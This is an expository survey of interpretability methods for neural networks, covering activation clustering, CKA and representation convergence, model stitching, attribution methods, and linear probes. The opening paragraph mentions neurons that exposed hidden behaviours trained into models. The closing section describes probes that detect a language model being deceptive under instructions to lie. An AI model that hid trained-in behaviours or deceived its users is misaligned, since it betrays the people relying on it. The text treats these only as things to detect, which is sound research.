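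Researchers can use neurons as tools without settling what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they output, without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

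## Mapping similarities between activations and comparing networks

Researchers can study a whole layer, without first deciding what each neuron does, by finding which inputs produce similar activations. They run the network on a set of inputs, record the layer's activation vector for each one, and measure the distance between each pair of vectors, usually the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). In the earlier network with eight inputs and three hidden units, inputs 3 and 4 produce the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which are 1 apart. The vectors for inputs 3 and 8 are 1.5 apart.

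The activation vectors for a hundred inputs have 4,950 distances between them, too many to read as a list. Hierarchical clustering turns these distances into a tree by joining the two closest vectors into a group, then repeatedly merging the closest groups until only one remains. Principal component analysis instead finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along two of these directions, called components, gives a two-dimensional view of a space with many dimensions.

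Both methods produce a picture whether or not the activations have any meaningful structure. For example, clustering would produce a tree for the eight-input network, even though its task makes no pair of inputs more alike than any other.

### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Its input units hold a window of seven letters, and its output units give the sound of the middle one. The network has 80 hidden units between them, and about a fifth of these are highly active for any given input. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities.

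Sejnowski and Rosenberg analyzed all 80 hidden units together. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the hidden activations over every occurrence in the training words. This gave 79 vectors, which they clustered into a tree. The highest branches separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound.

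Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job. (Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoder features can also change from run to run.) Yet the three trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details.

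The split between vowels and consonants is not very surprising, because NETtalk's output units encode features of pronunciation, such as the height of a vowel or whether a consonant is a stop, so the desired outputs already separate the two groups. The lower branches are more informative because their mixture of spelling and sound matches neither the input code nor the output code.

### Elman's word-prediction networks

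In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) chose a task in which neither the input code nor the output code gave such hints. His network read short sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit and its own output unit, so the codes made "cat" no more like "mouse" than like "smash". The network was recurrent. At each step, its 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their previous activations, so the hidden vector also depended on earlier words.

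After training the network, Elman averaged the hidden vectors for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs. The verbs were grouped by whether they require, allow or exclude a direct object. The nouns were divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Elman had used categories like these to generate the sentences, but the network received only the words.

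Tony Plate warned Elman that the averaging could create such classes by itself. "Cat" and "mouse" tend to follow the same words, and the hidden vector partly reflects those words, so the two words' average vectors would be close even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors, of which there were more than 27,000. He reports that this gave the same tree and that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. This shows that the averaging did not create the tree, but clustering the vectors of an untrained network would have tested more directly whether the classes came from learning.

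The individual vectors also reflected sentence position. Most occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence grouped together, as did most of those at the end, and the same was true of "girl". Elman then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so its position could only have come from the preceding words.

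A tree shows which states are close, but not how the network moves between them. In 1991 Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses and used principal components to follow its hidden state from word to word. The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared two sentences absent from its training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their paths stayed apart through the shared words "who boys chase" and met at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects what can follow. Each relative clause traced a shifted copy of the main clause's path, and the shift indicated how deeply the clause was embedded. This pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

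The match between the paths and the grammar is good evidence that the network tracked number. The plot of embedded clauses is weaker evidence, because Elman plotted the first component against the eleventh, one of many pairs he could have chosen. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may not match how much the network uses them.

### Comparing networks with different units

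The two exclusive-or networks gave the same answers with different hidden units, so comparing outputs does not show whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. Comparing activations unit by unit doesn't work either, because unit 5 in one network has no counterpart in another, and the networks may have different numbers of units. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used this problem to argue against Paul Churchland, who held that a concept's meaning is its position in a space of activations. They asked how anyone could tell whether two people's concepts match if their spaces have different axes.

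In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) argued that two networks have similar representations if the distances between activations in one match those in the other. For m inputs, each network gives m(m − 1)/2 distances, one for each pair of inputs, and the correlation between the two lists measures how similar the representations are. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with 3 to 10 hidden units to sort colour samples into five categories from measurements of the light each sample reflected. The distances in different networks had an average correlation of 0.934 with each other, but only 0.232 with the distances between the inputs.

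The networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. But they all had to sort the samples into the same five colours, and a network that does this tends to put two reds close together and a red and a blue far apart. That alone produces a high correlation, even if the networks differ in which reds they place closest together.

Neuroscientists use the same idea in representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. Researchers make a table of how dissimilar the brain's recorded responses are for every pair of stimuli, make another from a model's activations, and compare the two.

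Other methods look for matching directions instead of matching distances. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum of units in the other, then the next best pair, and so on. SVCCA (2017) first discards the smaller principal components, which are often noise. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a score stays the same under every reversible linear mixing of the units, as canonical correlation does, it is the same for all layers with at least as many units as there are test inputs. This is because a linear mixture of that many units can generally fit any set of values.

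### Centred kernel alignment, with an example

Kornblith and colleagues proposed using centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY is the product of two units' activations, one from each network, summed over all inputs, so it is large if the two units vary together. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Comparing inputs rather than units gives the same number. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

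Suppose network A has two units, network B has one, and both receive four inputs.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| car | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| bus | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Every column already averages zero, so no centering is needed. The dot product of A's first unit with B's unit is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, and that of A's second unit with B's unit is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the numerator is 8² + 0² = 64. Within A, the units' dot products are 16 and 4 with themselves and 0 with each other, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(16² + 4²) ≈ 16.5. For B, ‖YᵀY‖ = 4. CKA is therefore 64/(16.5 × 4) ≈ 0.97.

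The score is very high even though only A can distinguish a cat from a dog. In A's activations, the difference between animals and vehicles is twice as large as the difference between cats and dogs, and squaring makes it count for much more. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that gives larger differences more weight. CKA stays the same if a network's activation space is rotated or all its activations are multiplied by the same number, but it changes if some directions are stretched and others are not. They argue that the size of a direction matters because it affects how networks learn, and because networks trained from different random starts have similar large components.

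### Do different networks learn the same thing?

In 2015, Li and colleagues drew attention to convergent learning, in which networks that start from different random weights often develop features that work in similar ways (*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, 2026). Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in such networks, which earlier scores had failed to do. They also found that wider networks were more alike, and that networks trained on different sets of images had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

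A network's architecture also affects how similar it appears to other networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks and found that the networks grouped by architecture under both SVCCA and CKA.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they suggested that as models grow and improve, their representations approach a single ideal one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This would hold across architectures and even between vision and language models, which researchers can compare by giving one model pictures and the other their captions. Much of the evidence came from neighbour overlap, which researchers measure by listing the k closest other inputs to each input in each model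 and counting how many appear on both lists.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher without being more alike. One reason is that their layers are wider. If two layers of d units contain only independent random noise, their CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,000. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, but it still grows with width. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 pairs and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

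Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They kept one model's activations in order, randomly reassigned the other's to different inputs, and recalculated the score many times. When the original analysis took the best match over all layers, they did the same for each shuffle. They set real scores that did not clearly exceed the shuffled ones to zero and kept 1 as the maximum for the rest. This correction removed most of the trend towards greater similarity in CKA and other global scores. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant. The overlap expected by chance is only k/(n − 1), whatever the width. The distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall layout.

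Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure. The agreement about neighbours is better supported, since it remains after the correction.

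*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. Shuffling makes chance an unlikely explanation for the shared neighbours, but it doesn't show whether they come from a shared model of reality or from shared habits in the data people produce.

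Shuffling also doesn't remove similarity that comes from giving two networks the same inputs. An untrained network turns similar texts into fairly similar activations, so two networks can score as similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) ran the kind of control missing from Elman's study and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, against 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The comparison shows that a CKA of 0.6 isn't evidence that training made two models more alike. However, the 0.612 may not be left over from the untrained state, because training could have replaced one set of similarities with another.

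### High scores without shared computation

A few unusual inputs can produce a high CKA by themselves. When each network has a single unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. If one unit's activations on four inputs are 1, 1, −1, −1 and the other's are 1, −1, 1, −1, the correlation and CKA are both zero. Adding a fifth input on which both activations are 10 raises each unit's average to 2 and CKA to (80/84)² ≈ 0.91, although the activations on the original four inputs are still uncorrelated. Neighbour overlap is less affected by such inputs because each input counts equally, however far it lies from the others.

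Two networks can also produce the same distances by responding to different things. Suppose every animal in a set of test photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on a road. A network that detects animals and one that detects grass will group the photographs the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparisons between image networks and primate visual systems could have led to contradictory findings because researchers mistakenly inferred similar mechanisms from similar representations.

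Language models can represent their inputs similarly and still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* studied models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model computes an answer. Similarity was highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so someone using it to judge whether two models could replace each other would have been most confident on those problems.

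### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2014. A researcher takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, keeps the weights of both fixed, and trains only a small connecting layer S, usually a linear one:

output = B_late(S(A_early(x)))

If the combined network does B's task about as well as B did, A's activations contain the information B's later layers need, and a simple conversion can put it in a form those layers can use.

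In the example with four inputs, A's activations work for B because the connecting layer only has to halve A's first unit and ignore the second. The reverse fails if A's task requires telling cats from dogs, because B gives both an activation of 1 and no connecting layer can separate them. CKA is 0.97 in either direction, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Another option is to predict one network's activations from the other's by least squares, which *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also treats as a similarity score. A's activations predict B's perfectly, but B's account for only 80% of the variation in A's, and the remaining 20% includes the entire difference between A's activations for cats and dogs.

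A successful stitch does not prove that two networks compute the same way. If every animal stands on grass, the grass detector could give B's later layers everything they need, so the researcher should also test the combined network on photographs of animals indoors. The connecting layer may also learn part of the task during its own training. Keeping it linear limits this. Replacing A's early layers with those of an untrained network shows how much the connecting layer and B's later layers can achieve without anything A has learned.

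## Attributing an output to parts of the input

A person affected by a network's decision usually wants to know which parts of the input led to it. Attribution methods give a score to each part, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a loan application. Some scores describe how the output would respond to a small change in a word, and others describe how it would differ if the word were absent, which requires choosing what to put in its place.

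### Importance from derivatives and weights

In the 1990s, researchers who used small networks to predict from tabular data wanted to rank the input variables. One measure was the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output y changes with input i when the other inputs stay fixed. This derivative can be computed by extending the backward pass used in training to the inputs. Averaging its magnitude over the data gives each input a score for the ranking.

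Another measure needed only the weights. In 1991 G. David Garson proposed dividing each hidden unit's outgoing weight among the inputs, in proportion to the sizes of their incoming weights:

importance of input i ∝ Σⱼ |vⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output.

Such products can badly misstate an input's importance. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, which are never negative, and two hidden units. Both units use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first computes ReLU(3A + B), the second computes ReLU(3A), and the output is the first minus the second, which always equals B. But Garson's measure gives A a total of 3/4 + 1 = 1.75 and B a total of 1/4, so A gets 87.5% of the importance although A has no effect on the output.

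Keeping the signs of the weights fixes this example but not the exclusive-or network. There, each input has a direct weight of 1 to the output and a path through the hidden unit with a weight of 1 × −2 = −2, for a total of −1. Turning on one input when both are off turns the output on, even though the negative total suggests that each input always lowers the output. Because an input's effect depends on the other input, no fixed score per input can describe it, so later methods score one case at a time.

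### Gradients, relevance, LIME and Shapley values

Researchers compute a gradient saliency map by taking the derivative of a trained network's score for one class with respect to the pixels of a single image. This produces one number per pixel, which they display as a heatmap. Some variants multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it propagates them back through each ReLU. Grad-CAM uses derivatives at the last convolutional layer, which produces a coarser map.

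A derivative describes only tiny changes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the problem with a network that has one input:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient method attributes none of the output to x, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from 2015, starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer. It needs the network's weights and its activations for one input, and it produces a share of the score for each input feature. A simple version divides a unit's score among the units feeding it in proportion to what each contributed. However, two networks that always give the same output can receive different attributions, as in this example from Sundararajan and colleagues:

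f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. In f, the two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the final unit. Dividing the output in those proportions, ignoring the constant, gives them shares of 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the inputs contribute 2 and −1, so their shares are also 2 and −1.

LIME, from 2016, makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. It needs a rule for altering the input and a way to run the model, but not the model's weights, and it produces the linear model's coefficients. If every altered copy lies on a flat stretch of the function, as copies close to x = 2 do in the example above, LIME also gives the input no credit.

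Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The method needs a model, an input and replacement values for absent features. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Each feature's average change is its score, and the scores add up to the total change in output. The number of orders grows too fast with the number of features to try them all, so SHAP, a widely used version from 2017, approximates the average.

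### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method uses the network's gradients, an input and a baseline to produce one score per input feature. 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually approximate the integral well.

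In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the point on the line is 2α. The derivative is 1 until 2α reaches 1, then 0, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1. This equals the change in output from baseline to input. Integrated gradients scores always add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

A different baseline gives a different answer for the same network and input.

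| Baseline x′ | Output at baseline | Attribution to x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row compares x = 2 with a different baseline, so none of these is an error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. But the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is then zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero even if the network recognises an animal by its black fur.

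Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output rises only when the second input is changed from its baseline value, whichever input that is. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They had argued for integrated gradients from a list of desirable properties, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that others found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfied them. The paper proves uniqueness from other sets of properties, which helps in choosing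 a method only if the user needs those properties.

### Testing maps by randomising and retraining

A heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. The output of an edge detector would look convincing too, and it doesn't depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did, so the Guided Backpropagation maps couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned.

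Integrated gradients maps still looked like the bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, but their positive and negative scores were scrambled. The bird stayed visible because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image's outline shows through even when the gradients are meaningless.

The randomisation test also has limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. The original result still shows that a plausible map can be nearly independent of the weights, but it doesn't show which method is best for a new task.

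Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels with the highest scores contained the information needed for classification. Erasing those pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy is not enough to show this, because a network may fail simply from never having been trained on images with missing pixels. When they replaced a random 90% of pixels with the average colour, accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on similarly damaged images reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived.

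They therefore retrained networks after removing the pixels that each method ranked highest. Removing those chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Removing those chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of the image, lowered it far more than removing random pixels.

This benchmark also rewards something other than faithfulness to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before removing pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached about 62% accuracy after losing a random 90% of scattered pixels, but only 5% after losing one random rectangle of the same area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that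 their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed region may explain part of that success. The poor results of the basic methods are also ambiguous, because a retrained network can use cues that the original ignored. (Later tests of faithfulness often disagree with each other too.)

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions could reveal how a network behaves near an input, for instance whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score. The theorem applies under these conditions:

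- The method satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways under comparison near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

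Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of correctly recognising each behaviour. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

When a network has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the change in output from the baseline, however the output varies in between. Suppose one network computes y = x/2, and another computes y = 2x up to x = 1 and y = 3 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at x = 2, so x receives an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 2, increasing x raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

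The theorem covers the worst case over all permitted models, which training might never produce. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of local behaviour. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The theorem doesn't apply to purely linear models, which most methods describe correctly. Gradients also remain reliable for small enough changes to the input.

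*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. If two columns of data carry the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each network must change between them. A bank that retrains its model could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason for the same decision.

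### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are proportions that a network computes for each input, so they seem to offer an attribution without further computation. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks that processed a text and then used attention to combine the vectors for its words. One network classified a film review as negative, with much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights that focused on "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible.

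They also compared attention with gradient scores. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that encoded each word separately. The correlation may be lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. Training sets the attention weights together with the rest of the model, so changing only the weights can produce a model that training might never reach. They trained whole models to use alternative attention weights and sometimes succeeded, but those weights performed poorly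 when held fixed in a separate diagnostic model. The original weights therefore contained useful information that the alternatives lacked.

The reply shows that attention can be informative, but it doesn't show that the word with the most attention caused the answer. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the dispute to be resolved soon. The objection about mixing also applies to transformers, where the residual stream at one position soon contains information from other positions. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that attention shows where information may flow, but not always what that information is or whether the output depends on it.

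### Training a model to support attribution

Most attribution methods explain networks that nobody trained to handle missing inputs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) of Guide Labs changed the training instead. They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Δℓ is the actual change in an output token's score, Δ̂ℓ is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the permitted error. The criterion also requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention.

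The model Steerling-8B is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so its training inputs regularly include a mask token that means "no information here". This token gives integrated gradients a more natural baseline than a vector of zeros. The points on the line between the baseline and the input are less natural, because each position in the training inputs holds either a word or the mask, never a blend of the two.

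Just before the output, the model also expresses its internal state as a sum of learned concepts and a remainder. Each output score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so removing a concept at that point changes the score by the predicted amount (ξ = 0). The architecture doesn't guarantee this for input tokens, and the sum doesn't explain how the input activated each concept. Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

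### Uses that remain defensible

Gradients suit questions about very small changes to the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can account for the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a baseline, which is useful if the user cares about that comparison. For example, a lender could use them to explain why an applicant's score differs from that of a named reference applicant, but shouldn't treat the attributions as advice on what to change.

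Researchers also use attributions to find things to test, and heatmaps have helped them discover shortcuts that networks had learned. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture. In a network that classified questions, they found that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

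A researcher can check such a suspicion by changing the suspected part of the input and running the network again. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method works best when an attribution or a person's knowledge of the data has already narrowed the search.

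## Decoding activations into labels, words and sentences

Researchers decode activations to find out what a network represented about a word, whereas a heatmap may show only that the word mattered to an output. Decoding turns the vector at some layer into a label such as "noun", a list of words or a sentence. Every decoder does some computation of its own, and a decoder that is itself a language model also has a lot of knowledge, so a readable result may come from the activations or from the decoder. Much of the research on decoding is about determining which.

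### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property of the input from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues give the linear form as

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation vector at one layer and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records h for each, and adjusts only W and b to reduce the prediction errors. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of its training.

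In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate probe on each layer of several image classifiers to predict the class of the image. Accuracy tended to rise with depth. The exclusive-or network helps explain what the probes' accuracy measures. A linear probe on the two inputs can get at most three of the four cases right. If the probe also receives the hidden unit's activation, it can get all four right, because the output unit computes the answer from a weighted sum of the same three numbers. The inputs already determine the answer, and the hidden unit puts that information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

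Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used a probe to look for a whole grammatical tree. In such a tree, links connect the words of a sentence, and the distance d(i, j) between two words is the number of links from one to the other. The probe is a matrix B, trained so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

The distances are squared because ordinary distances can't match some trees. For example, if three words are each linked directly to a fourth, each is 1 link from it and 2 links from the other two. No arrangement of points has these distances, but the squared distances match if the three words lie 1 unit from the fourth in directions at right angles to each other. The probe recovered fairly accurate trees from ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, and clearly worse ones from a network with random weights.

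### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn the task itself. A probe with hidden layers might memorise that "cat" is a noun, and then use the activations only to identify the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with meaningless labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

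selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes predict parts of speech from the same layer, with these results.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| With a hidden layer | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising words, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the layer. Low selectivity means that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the layer has the property, but it doesn't show that the layer lacks it. The control can detect a probe that memorises words, but not one that works out a general rule from them.

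### How easily a probe can learn the property

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a property is to extract from activations as well as the probe's final accuracy. They imagined sending the correct labels to someone who has only the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels without a probe, trains a probe on that batch, uses it to send the next one, and retrains as labels accumulate.

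For example, a dataset might have 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Encoding the first 100 takes one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on each of the next 300, they take 97 bits to encode. After retraining on all 400, the probe might reach 0.95 on each of the last 600, which take 44 bits, for a total of 241. On a different layer, the probe might reach only 0.6 after 100 examples but still 0.95 after 400, for a total of 365. Final accuracy is the same on both layers, but the property is easier to learn from the first.

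In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected to the preference for simple probes. A weak probe underestimates how much information about a property the activations contain, so researchers who want to measure that information should use the best probe they can find. But processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, so a perfect probe would do at least as well on the raw sentence as on any layer. Its accuracy would therefore show nothing about what the network had achieved.

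The exclusive-or network shows that the objection is correct about information. Probing results make more sense as claims that a layer has put a property in a form that simple operations, like those in the next layer, can use. Such a claim requires a limit on what the probe can do, so researchers should report that limit along with the accuracy.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A network may not use a property to produce its answers, even if the property is easy to decode from its activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the models' activations.

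Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the property and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If a probe finds a yes-or-no property along direction w, the method subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), h·w is 3 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h̃ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The product of h̃ and w is zero, so the original probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still detect it along another direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure until no linear probe can detect it. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations.

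Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since losing any part of an activation can do damage. Barez and colleagues point out that erasing one property may damage others that share its directions, and that if erasing it changes nothing, the network may have kept a second copy of the property elsewhere.

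### Probes for deception on new kinds of data

Researchers have used probes to read board positions from game-playing networks and, more recently, to detect when a language model is being deceptive. To train a deception probe, researchers commonly run a model under paired instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and train the probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They usually score the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

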